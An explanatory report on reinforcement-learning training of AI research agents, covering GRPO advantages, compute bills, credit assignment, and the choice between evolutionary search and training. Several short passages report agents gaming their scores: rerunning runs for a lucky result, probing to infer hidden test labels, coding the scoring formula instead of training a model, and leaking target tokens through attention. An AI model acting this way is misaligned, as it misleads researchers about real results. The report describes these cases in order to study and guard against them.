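# Rewarding AI research agents with the results of machine-learning experiments: cost, delay and credit assignment

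## Rewards that come from running an experiment

A machine-learning experiment tests an idea about how to train a model. Someone writes the training code, runs it on graphics processors for minutes or days, and measures how well the trained model performs. Language models can now do much of this work. A research agent is a language model that has access to a terminal and a processor and can write the code, run it, read the output and try again.

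Reinforcement learning methods let a model act, score the outcome, and update the model to make the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers already use them to teach language models mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost immediately. To apply them to a research agent, developers run the experiments that the agent proposes and use the results as the score. These experiments are expensive to run, and the score carries less information than developers would like.

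### One episode from start to finish

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup typical of the field. Its training tasks derive from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants train a model on the labelled data provided and upload predictions for data whose labels the organisers keep back. In one competition, contestants had to identify the animal species in a photograph, using 23 classes, a few of them very common and most of them rare.

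The agent starts with a description of the data and the goal, and an instruction to write one Python script that trains a model and saves its predictions to submission.csv. It has one tool that runs Python and another that grades the file. It may make one tool call per turn, and during training Zhou and colleagues stop it after 20 turns.

In an attempt at the animal task, the agent might first write a script that loads the photographs and trains a small image classifier. The script crashes because a column in the label file doesn't have the name the agent assumed. The agent reads the error message, corrects the name and runs the script again. Training finishes after a few minutes, and the log shows high accuracy on the common animals and almost none on the rare ones. The agent changes the training objective so that mistakes on rare animals count for more, runs the script a third time, sees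 better results and submits. A grader then compares the predictions with labels that the agent has never seen and returns a score.

The hidden labels matter because a model can memorise its training examples, so its score on those would be weak evidence of how well it handles new photographs. In Kaggle-style benchmarks, the score usually reflects where the predictions would have ranked on the competition's leaderboard.

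Some setups don't divide the work into turns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) mostly have the agent write its plan and whole program in one go. The environment runs the program once, and the score on the test data becomes the reward.

### From a score to an update

An episode is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final score. Its trajectory is the record of the agent's actions and the environment's responses, such as a script, an error message, a corrected script and a log. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given everything that has happened so far. A terminal reward is a score that comes only at the end of the episode.

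Training should change the policy's parameters, written θ, so that the average reward goes up. The obvious route would be to differentiate the reward with respect to θ, but no formula connects a parameter inside a language model to a leaderboard position. Policy-gradient methods go around the problem. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of two sorts of factor: the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain θ. The gradient of the average reward J then comes out as

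$$\nabla J(\theta) = E\Big[\,R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where R is the terminal reward, a_t the action at turn t, h_t everything the agent has seen by then, and π_θ the policy. In words: run some episodes, then raise the probability of every action in each of them in proportion to the reward. The experiment enters only as the number R. It can be as long and as opaque as one likes, since nobody has to differentiate through it. The update also applies only to text that the agent wrote; trainers leave the logs and error messages out of the calculation.

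This estimator, called REINFORCE, is correct on average but very noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of the approach, because the gradient is hard to estimate with low variance even though it is easy to write down. Suppose every episode on the animal task earns between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula then makes every action taken in every episode more likely, including the bad ones, and the increase is only slightly larger for some actions than for others. These small differences add up to a preference only after a great many episodes.

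The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, the policy's expected reward on the task, from the reward it received. The difference, called the advantage, is positive when an episode earns more than expected and negative when it earns less. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the action taken. This is because the action probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline's effects on them cancel out on average.

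Where should the baseline come from? *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the answer that most of the work on research agents now builds on, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The trainer runs several episodes on the same task, called a group, and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here is a group of four on the animal task, with invented rewards. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation about 0.295.

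| Episode | What the agent did | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Script crashed, no predictions | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.70 |
| B | Plain classifier | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.34 |
| C | Plain classifier, longer training | 0.64 | +0.14 | +0.48 |
| D | Extra weight on rare animals | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.88 |

The update makes everything the agent wrote in D more likely and everything it wrote in A less likely. B and C also become more likely, mostly because they ran. If the crash were replaced with a fourth working program that scored 0.68, the mean would rise to 0.67 and the standard deviation would fall to about 0.059. The advantage of C would then drop from +0.48 to −0.51, so the update would make C less likely even though its score had not changed.

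Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, notes that the division favours tasks on which the attempts hardly differ. The results of training runs vary a little with the random seed that sets their starting point, so when a group's results are nearly identical, differences due only to luck can produce a full-sized update. If all four rewards are equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the version in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the four experiments.

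*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO. PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the value function, which is trained alongside the policy to predict the remaining reward from each point in a trajectory. GRPO drops that network but needs extra episodes on each task. It keeps PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in a single update.

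### Compared with a unit test

Much of the reinforcement learning done on programming agents relies on unit tests, short programs that check whether other code gives the expected output. These tests can give the agent a reward within seconds of a bug fix. Machine-learning experiments take longer. When Zhou and colleagues timed programs for standard machine-learning tasks, a single run took nearly 200 seconds on average. An agent may launch such a run at every turn, in every episode of every group, so running the experiments can easily take more compute than generating the agent's text.

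The expense matters more because each reward carries little information. GRPO computes one advantage per episode and copies it to every token, the word fragments in which a language model writes. In episode D of the table, the decision to put more weight on rare animals probably earned the score, but the wrong column name at the start, its correction and any idle remark along the way all receive the same +0.88. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a trajectory caused its result, and a terminal reward leaves it almost entirely unsolved. Failures are just as uninformative. Yang and colleagues point out that if test performance is the only reward, a program that did everything right except save its predictions in the correct place gets the same reward as one that failed to load the data.

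Mathematics problems share this weakness, since one score for the final answer covers a whole page of reasoning. But there the trainer can sample many answers to average out random variation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, whereas Zhou and colleagues ran four episodes per task, and only after making the experiments much faster. Averaging also reduces random error slowly. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many experiments.

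Rewards are also delayed, because the agent is scored only when an episode ends. Earlier work on Kaggle-style tasks often allowed an agent up to 24 hours per episode. The trainer can leave processors idle until the scores come in, or keep updating the policy in the meantime, in which case each score applies to an older version of the policy.

Each reward is expensive, arrives late, and covers many decisions with one number. These difficulties make each other worse. More episodes would help with credit assignment but would cost more. Longer experiments tend to be closer to the research people care about, but they are also more expensive and delay the reward further.

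### Who wants such training

The companies that build the most capable models openly want research agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One reason is that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper. The other is alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, since an automated researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". People at the company still set the research priorities, and OpenAI expects compute to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

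Progress has been fastest where somebody fixes the measure of success in advance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives each new model, which must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had reached about 52-fold. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic still finds large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue. The speed-up test does not measure this judgement, because the task supplies the goal.

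Open-ended research is much further off. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two frontier models 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour) and asked for a new training technique to rival one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains. Both models also repeated near-identical training runs until random variation produced a flattering score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the result. A reward computed from the best of many reruns would reinforce this behaviour.

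### Alignment questions that an experiment can score

For alignment research to supply rewards of this kind, someone has to turn the question into a number, and for some questions that is possible. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, as a stand-in for humans supervising systems smarter than themselves. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

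(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The score measures how much of the gap is closed between the teacher's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement on the teacher, and 1 means the whole gap is closed. Each fine-tuning run took under two hours. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on held-out data. A team of nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days.

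*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) took a similar approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods, applied each to a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score based on several public benchmarks. The score is the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method gets zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. A separate check disqualifies methods that damage general ability.

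Both studies used the scores to steer agents whose parameters stayed fixed, but the same scores could in principle serve as training rewards. Most alignment research has no such score, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Chen and colleagues give two examples of hard-to-supervise problems: scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people cannot easily judge, and eliciting what a model knows but does not report. An experiment on hidden knowledge can only be graded by someone who has another way of finding out what the model knows, and outside artificial test cases nobody does. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make these problems tractable too, but when they tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was within the noise.

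A clear numerical score can still reward the wrong behavior. The agents of Wen and colleagues found that the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, which let them score well without using the weak teacher. They also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers could inspect these tricks and discard them. In reinforcement learning, a trick that nobody catches receives a positive advantage, and the update makes it more common. Yang and colleagues saw something similar on a task that asks for the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment. Their agent settled on a program that trained no model, but coded the scoring formula directly and searched the test tweets for the phrase that scored highest.

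## Estimating the compute bill before training starts

A developer can work out most of the bill for training a research agent before renting a single processor. The largest part is usually the execution cost, meaning the compute that goes into running the agent's experiments. It is a product of six numbers:

$$\text{execution GPU-hours} = U \times K \times G \times E \times g \times h$$

The experiments in a training run use U × K × G × E × g × h GPU-hours. U is the number of policy updates, K the number of tasks per update, G the number of episodes per task (the group size), and E the number of experiments the agent runs per episode. Each experiment occupies g GPUs for h hours. Multiplying the total by the rental price per GPU-hour gives the cost in dollars. The developer then adds the cost of generating the agent's text, updating the policy, and grading if a model does it, plus an allowance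 for failed runs and idle machines.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, whose Kaggle-style tasks the previous section described, use a shorter formula in which the cost per training example grows with group size × maximum number of turns × execution time. This is a worst case because it assumes the agent runs a full experiment at every turn.

### One update at 427 GPU-hours

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a task that suits the formula because every experiment takes the same time. The agent proposes changes to the code that trains a small language model with 124 million parameters. The task adapts a public contest in which entrants train the model as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. Si and colleagues instead stop every run after 25 minutes and score it by how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

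Suppose that each update uses 128 proposals, with one experiment per proposal on eight GPUs:

128 × 8 × 25/60 ≈ 427 GPU-hours

The total is the same whether the 128 proposals form one large group on one task or 16 groups of eight on different tasks.

An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, one update costs about $1,260 and one proposal about $10. The price also depends on the measure used. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Newer chips are faster but cost more, at $6.88 an hour for an H200 and $9.52 for a B200. Prices may also change considerably during a long project. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract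 Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, whereas The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia hardware.

The bill depends on the number of updates, which varies widely between projects. Among small projects that stopped early, *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes a GRPO run of 38 updates, and Danau5tin, in *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, ran 54 with an agent that writes training jobs for smaller models. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains agents to operate desktop software, used 1,000. For the 25-minute experiments, 50 updates would cost about $63,000 and 1,000 updates about $1.26 million, before any of the additions.

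GPU-hours also don't show how long training takes. Running all 128 proposals at once takes 25 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. With 64 GPUs the rental bill is the same, but only eight proposals fit at a time, so an update takes six hours and 40 minutes, and 100 updates take four weeks.

E is the easiest term to underestimate. The AI company Prime Intellect runs a similar contest for agents on nodes of eight H200s, where an agent can claim a record only after training its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds. The repetition is sensible because averaging eight runs cuts the random error by a factor of almost three. Computing a training reward the same way would take about 3,400 GPU-hours per update instead of 427.

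### Text gets cheaper in bulk, experiments do not

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and when it serves a single episode, it spends most of its time on that reading. With batching, it can read the weights once and compute the next token for, say, 50 episodes together in only slightly more time than for one. The saving shrinks once arithmetic, or the memory that holds each episode's history, becomes the limit.

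Experiments cannot share work in this way. Each proposal is a different program that trains its own set of weights and has to run in its own sandbox, an environment isolated from other programs. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that an extra trajectory takes little additional compute to generate but requires another full experiment to execute. They use a language model to predict most of the results and run experiments for only about 10% of groups, which makes training three to four times faster. If the predictions took no time and nothing else changed, execution must have taken roughly 74 to 83% of the original training time. The predictions do take some time, so the true share was probably higher.

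They understate the extra compute for generation when they call it negligible, at least for agents with long episodes. Even without machine-learning experiments, the *CUA-Gym* run with a 35-billion-parameter model used about 23,040 GPU-hours, or 23 per update, mostly on rollouts. The 25-minute experiments would need more than 18 times as much per update, so generation would add only modestly to the total. With 15-second experiments, generation could easily use more compute than the experiments.

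The bill from a real project supports this. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four Claude Opus 5.5 agents a node of eight GPUs each and had them turn a raw 4-billion-parameter language model into a useful assistant. Over 104 hours the agents used 3,086 GPU-hours, which cost about $10,800 at $3.49 each. Generating the agents' text accounted for only 9% of the total cost, even though they ran on an expensive commercial model. The agents themselves were not trained. If they had been, with the whole campaign treated as one episode, a single score would have cost about $12,000.

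### Judges, failed runs and sandboxes

Judging the results of an experiment can add to the compute bill. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to reproduce figures from published papers, with a limit of 60 minutes on one-seventh of an H200. Three copies of a judge then inspect the work for up to ten minutes each, with access to the same computing resources as the agent. If they use all their time, judging adds 30 minutes of GPU time, half the agent's limit. The agent's hour of GPU time costs under a dollar because seven experiments fit on one card. Both the agent and the judge also call a commercial coding model, which costs extra.

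Failed runs depend on who writes the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for Si and colleagues, 90% ran successfully on the 25-minute task and 84% on a second task about improving GRPO. When GPT-5 implemented the same ideas, the rates fell to 78% and 42%. If a share s of runs succeeds and a failed run costs a fraction f of a successful one, then

cost per valid result = cost of one successful run × (1 + f(1 − s)/s)

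At a success rate of 42%, failures that run to the end before crashing multiply the cost per successful run by 2.4, while failures that crash after 5% of the run time add only 7%. A trainer usually keeps the failures and gives them a reward of zero instead of replacing them, so the bill doesn't rise. But the group then contains fewer results worth comparing, because only 54 of 128 proposals would return a score.

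Si and colleagues reduce failures by having a coding model draft ten versions of the code change for each idea and revise, up to twice, any that don't fit the existing program. An update with 128 ideas can therefore require up to 3,840 model calls. At 5,000 tokens per call and $15 per million tokens, the output would cost about $290, compared with $1,260 for the experiments.

Sandboxes add their own delays. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured these delays at Amazon, where 122 training runs for coding agents used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. Demand comes in bursts because a trainer starts many episodes at once. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, half the sandboxes were ready after 116 seconds and all of them after 308 seconds. An open-source alternative took 547 seconds. A two-minute wait adds 8% to a 25-minute experiment, but more than three-quarters to the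 running time of an agent that does ten 15-second experiments in one sandbox.

Idle time can matter more than start-up. In the Amazon runs, sandboxes were idle 74 to 91% of the time while the model generated its next action. These sandboxes had only CPUs and memory, but if each had reserved a GPU for the whole episode, the GPU bill would have been roughly four to eleven times what the work required. Si and colleagues avoid this by preparing the code on a machine without GPUs and assigning GPUs only when a program is ready to run.

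When experiments are long, the agent is the one that waits. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a project that lasted about ten weeks, roughly 90% of which was spent queueing or training. Zhou, Wang and colleagues' agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs.

Some sandboxes keep running when nobody needs them anymore. If a trainer cancels a request that the cluster has already accepted, the sandbox may start anyway, while a retry starts another. In one stress test, Yan and colleagues found at least 4,181 more live sandboxes than agents to use them. The six-term formula does not count these extra sandboxes, but comparing the number of machines on the invoice with the number of episodes in the log can help reveal them.

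### What a fixed budget buys

People more often start with a budget than with a number of updates. Dividing a budget of B GPU-hours by the other terms gives the number of updates it can pay for:

$$U = \frac{B}{K \times G \times E \times g \times h}$$

Suppose the budget is 10,000 H100-hours, which costs about $29,500 at the November price. Suppose also that each experiment uses one GPU, each episode contains ten experiments, and each update uses 64 episodes, eight for each of eight tasks.

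| Time per experiment | Experiments | Episodes | Updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 seconds | 2,400,000 | 240,000 | 3,750 |
| 200 seconds | 180,000 | 18,000 | 281 |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 24 hours | 416 | 41 | 0 |

The 200-second row matches the standard tasks that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues timed, and the 15-second row matches the miniature versions they made. Shortening experiments from 200 seconds to 15 raises the number of updates from a few hundred to a few thousand. At one hour per experiment, the same money pays for 15 updates, fewer than in any of the training runs above. At 24 hours per experiment, it runs out before the first update is complete. If 24 hours is the time for a whole episode rather than a single experiment, the budget pays for 416 episodes, or six updates.

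Someone with too few updates can reduce K or G, but smaller groups make each update noisier. They can also reduce h, as most published training set-ups do.

| Set-up | Trains the agent? | Experiment and hardware | Time | Group size or number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Kaggle-style tasks with 50–200 examples | Under 15 seconds per run, at most 20 turns | Groups of 4 |
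| Si and colleagues | In some experiments | Small language model; 8 H100s in the original contest | 25 minutes per idea | 80 ideas per round of search |
| Falck and colleagues | Yes | Figure replication on one-seventh of an H200 | Up to 60 minutes per episode | 242 training tasks, 3 judgements per episode |
| *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* | Yes | Language-model pre-training | — | 128 episodes per update |
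| Danau5tin | Yes | GRPO training of a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters | — | About 1,750 jobs over 54 updates |
| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* | No | Image-recognition models, about 2,400 GPU-hours in all | Median run about 2.5 hours | One project |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues | No | Training of a 4-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs | 104 hours | One team of 4 agents, 500 jobs |

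The two projects with the longest experiments do not update the agent's parameters. One would expect this from the arithmetic, since each is already about as expensive as a small training run and produces one final result.

Larger tasks are being developed. OpenRSI, a benchmark project led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon laboratory, has published three sample tasks in which an agent tries to improve on a human recipe for developing a large model. The project calls them a preview and may still change them. They are intended for evaluating agents, for which one run per agent can be enough, but training with GRPO would require a group of runs. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. At $2.95 per H100-hour, a group of that size would cost the following:

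| Task | H100-hours per run | Cost of one run | Cost of a group of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training an image generator | 5,815 | $17,000 | $1.1 million |
| Designing an optimiser for pre-training | 18,432 | $54,000 | $3.5 million |
| Post-training a 122-billion-parameter model | 20,864 | $62,000 | $3.9 million |

Each group would contribute one task to one update. The group needing the least compute would occupy 1,000 H100s for more than two weeks, and the one needing the most for almost eight weeks. Even a group of four on the last task would cost about $246,000, so ordinary GRPO is impractical for tasks of this size.

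In the optimiser task, most of the compute goes to the largest model. The task tests a new optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training, on six models of increasing size. The smallest takes 17.6 GPU-hours and the largest 2,932, which is 82% of the GPU-hours needed to go through all six once.

### How much a GPU-hour teaches

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates how little information a terminal reward gives the learner. In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token of existing text and immediately receives the correct one. Each token can supply up to about 16 bits of information early in training, and around three later, when the model can guess most tokens. An episode that ends in success or failure supplies at most one bit, however long it was.

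Even that one bit requires a task on which the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1 and 0.08 at p = 0.01. GRPO makes the problem concrete. With a success rate of 5%, about 81% of groups of four contain four failures, and the policy learns nothing from them.

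The essay estimates that reinforcement learning with episodes of 10,000 to a million tokens yields a thousandth to a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training. That estimate covers only the compute for the model's own text, but a research agent's experiments also use compute. One of the 25-minute runs takes 3.3 GPU-hours, so a pass-or-fail reward would supply at most 0.3 bits per GPU-hour, or about one bit per $10. On the cheapest OpenRSI task, one bit would cost $17,000.

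Research tasks usually return a number, such as a loss or a leaderboard rank, which can hold more than one bit. The essay acknowledges this, but says a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Random variation between training runs supports this view. If two runs of the same program differ in the third decimal place, the fourth gives the learner no information about the program.

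These are upper limits on information, though, and reinforcement learning clearly works better than they suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why. Part of the explanation may be that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pre-training is the exact wording of unimportant web pages, while whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Oxford AIGI's essay also suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a narrow skill in depth but provides too little information to teach broadly. If that is right, a developer can reasonably hope to train an agent that is good at one family of experiments, but should be more careful about promising a general researcher from a few thousand scores.

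### Does expensive compute justify expensive tasks?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that if every attempt at a task costs this much, developers should also pay more for the task itself. They run Mechanize, which builds and sells training tasks, so they stand to gain if AI developers accept the argument.

They start from a group of 64 episodes with 500,000 tokens each. At $15 per million tokens, one use of the task costs $480. A developer will probably use it in about five training runs, which brings the total to $2,400. They argue that $100 is too little to spend on a task that uses this much compute, and predict that developers will raise spending on tasks in proportion to spending on compute, to a few thousand dollars per task.

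Their figure leaves out the cost of running the experiments. For a research task with the 25-minute experiments, a group of 64 adds about $630 each time the task is used. This more than doubles the cost and strengthens their case.

The inference to proportional spending is weak. Expensive compute makes a better task worth more, but how much to spend still depends on how much each extra dollar improves the task, and the argument includes no measurements of that. Some cheap tasks have worked well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues generate theirs automatically, and Falck and colleagues use an automated pipeline to turn 100 papers into 310 tasks, which they check by hand. Both groups trained agents that improved on tasks outside the training set.

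The argument is much stronger for checking tasks than for handcrafting them. Yan and colleagues ran the known correct solutions to 500 programming tasks under different conditions, and for 15 tasks, whether the solution passed depended on settings such as network access. On two tasks, submitting no change passed the tests. A faulty task returns a wrong reward in every episode that uses it. Their check takes at most 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task. For the 25-minute experiments, running a reference solution once would cost about $10, while the first group of 64 episodes on a broken task would waste $630.

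## Choosing between training the agent and searching with it

When a budget covers only a few hundred experiments, a developer may do better to search with the agent than to train it. In a search, the developer keeps the agent's weights fixed, runs the experiments it proposes, and adds the results to the prompt for the next round of proposals. This produces one good program for one task, and the model retains nothing from the search once it ends. Training usually takes many more experiments, but the trained model may also do better on the next task.

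### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search works like breeding: make many variants, keep the good ones, and make new variants from those. Si and colleagues applied it to research ideas written by language models. Their procedure goes like this:

1. The model proposes a batch of ideas for improving an existing program.
2. An automated executor turns each idea into code, runs it and records the score.
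3. The search keeps the ideas that beat the original program.
4. For part of the next batch, the model sees some of these winners and writes variants that combine their strengths. For the rest, it sees a random sample of all earlier ideas and has to propose something different.
5. The executor runs the new batch, and the cycle repeats.

At first, half of each new batch consists of variants, and that share grows in later rounds.

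Si and colleagues tried this on two tasks. One is the 25-minute pre-training task whose cost is estimated above. Its score is 1/loss, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. In the original contest, the model trains until it reaches a loss of 3.28, so a poor idea could run far longer than a good one. The time limit prevents this. The other task is to improve GRPO itself as a way of teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Its score is the best validation accuracy reached within a fixed training time.

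Both tasks needed protection against cheating. During development, several proposals changed the model's attention mechanism in a way that gave it access to the tokens it was supposed to predict. The final evaluation therefore makes the model predict one token at a time. On the GRPO task, the executor cannot modify the validation code.

| Task | Original program | Best after ten rounds of search | Best human |
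|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Improving GRPO (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to reach a loss of 3.28) | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The human result on the GRPO task comes from a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. A lead of 0.6 points is too small to mean much, especially for the best of 500 noisy scores. On the pre-training task, the human record in December 2025 was still more than nine times as fast as the search's best program.

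The models also differed in how long they kept improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler method without GRPO's clipping rule worked better on this task. It tuned that method's settings and reached 69.4% by round two, but did not improve after that. GPT-5 also levelled off early. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better programs, and its best pre-training recipe came in round nine.

### How much the search itself adds

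The simplest alternative to the search is best-of-N sampling, which asks for N independent proposals, runs them all and keeps the best. Si and colleagues compared the search with best-of-N on the pre-training task, using GPT-5. The search did clearly better when both methods had 160 ideas, and also when both had 240.

More elaborate search methods have a weaker record. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested a simple search that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran, regardless of score. On ten Kaggle competitions with 24 hours each, it beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two. So showing the model its earlier work seems to help a good deal, while the rules for choosing which work to show seem to matter less.

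Gideoni and colleagues also found that a noisy score makes a search pick candidates that scored well by luck. In searches for ways to combine several language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems, the winners scored more than ten percentage points lower on a new test than on the validation questions. A hand-written majority vote dropped by about five points, so the new test's greater difficulty explains only part of the winners' drop. They propose scoring every candidate cheaply, then re-running only about the top 20% more carefully, which they estimate costs half as much as scoring every candidate carefully.

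A search guided by scores can also discard a good idea because the first program to try it was poor. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a competition on classifying brain activity, where lower scores are better. An image network applied to pictures of the signal's frequencies scored 0.557, and two variants of it did worse. A score-based search then treated the approach as exhausted and switched to hand-crafted features, and the programs built from those scored 4.08 and 9.43. In the paper's own system, a language model reads the training logs before it chooses what to build on. The logs showed that the error was still falling when both variants stopped training, so the system kept the approach and eventually reached 0.467.

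### Reinforcement learning on the same tasks

Si and colleagues then used the executor to supply rewards for GRPO, training Qwen3-30B, an open model, separately on each task. Every episode started from the same prompt, which contained the original program and a request to improve it. Each group had 256 ideas on the GRPO task and 128 on the pre-training task. An idea whose code failed received a reward of zero.

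The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 updates on the GRPO task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 updates on the pre-training task. But the best reward in each batch fluctuated with no upward trend.

The batches show why. At the start of pre-training, 51 of the 128 ideas used one of two simple changes: replacing one kind of normalisation layer with another, or averaging the model's weights over recent training steps. By the end, 119 did. The model also wrote less reasoning before each idea as training went on. Early in training, the ideas with the longest reasoning were more likely to fail to run than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that the model learned to think less because longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which crash more often.

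The scale of the reward probably made this worse. The original pre-training program has a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307, while the best program from the whole search has a loss of 3.141, which gives 0.318. An agent therefore gets 0.307 for code that runs and changes nothing important, and only another 0.011 for matching the best program. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't fix this, because the crashes largely determine the standard deviation. The final average reward of 0.246 is still below the 0.307 the agent would get by leaving the program unchanged.

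Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the GRPO task and stopped each early:

- They put ideas from the previous update into the prompt, which brought no significant improvement.
- They added a bonus of up to 0.3 for longer output. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward stopped rising.
- They penalised ideas for sharing words with earlier ones. The ideas stayed varied, but the reward rose no faster than in ordinary training.

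The word-overlap penalty may have targeted the wrong kind of variety. *REI* (2026) trained a model to generate research ideas with GRPO and found that the wording stayed diverse while the methods narrowed. Rebalancing the training data across types of method made little difference. Both the best of eight ideas and the average did improve on the training task, but the gains disappeared on other tasks.

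Si and colleagues' results do not allow a fair comparison of search and training, because they searched with three of the strongest models of the time, whose weights outsiders cannot train freely, but used reinforcement learning on a much weaker one. Training also used about 8,700 experiments on the pre-training task, compared with 800 for each model's search. At $2.95 per H100-hour, those experiments would cost roughly $86,000 for training and $8,000 for each search.

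### Why a higher average need not raise the best result

Suppose a model can propose two kinds of change to a program that scores 0.48. A safe change always scores 0.50. An ambitious change scores 0.70 one time in 20 and 0.30 the rest of the time, so it averages 0.32. The table shows a batch of 128 proposals before and after training shifts the model towards safe changes.

| | Safe | Ambitious | Average reward | Chance of at least one 0.70 | Expected best |
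|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 64 | 64 | 0.41 | 96% | 0.69 |
| After training | 122 | 6 | 0.49 | 26% | 0.55 |

The average goes up by 0.08 and the expected best result goes down by 0.14.

GRPO pushes the model in this direction even though each success gets a large reward. Before training, an ambitious change that works scores 0.29 above the average, but 19 fail for each one that works, and each failure scores 0.11 below the average. Together the failures outweigh the success by about seven to one. If the model could predict which ambitious changes would work, the update could favour just those, but in research it often can't do so without running the experiment.

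For many purposes, it is right to train for the average result. Someone who will run the agent once on each task and must use whatever it produces should prefer safe changes, but ambitious changes are better for someone who can run 128 proposals and keep the best one.

### Training for the maximum

One solution is to put the best result into the training objective. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this with a quantity called max@k, the expected highest reward among k attempts:

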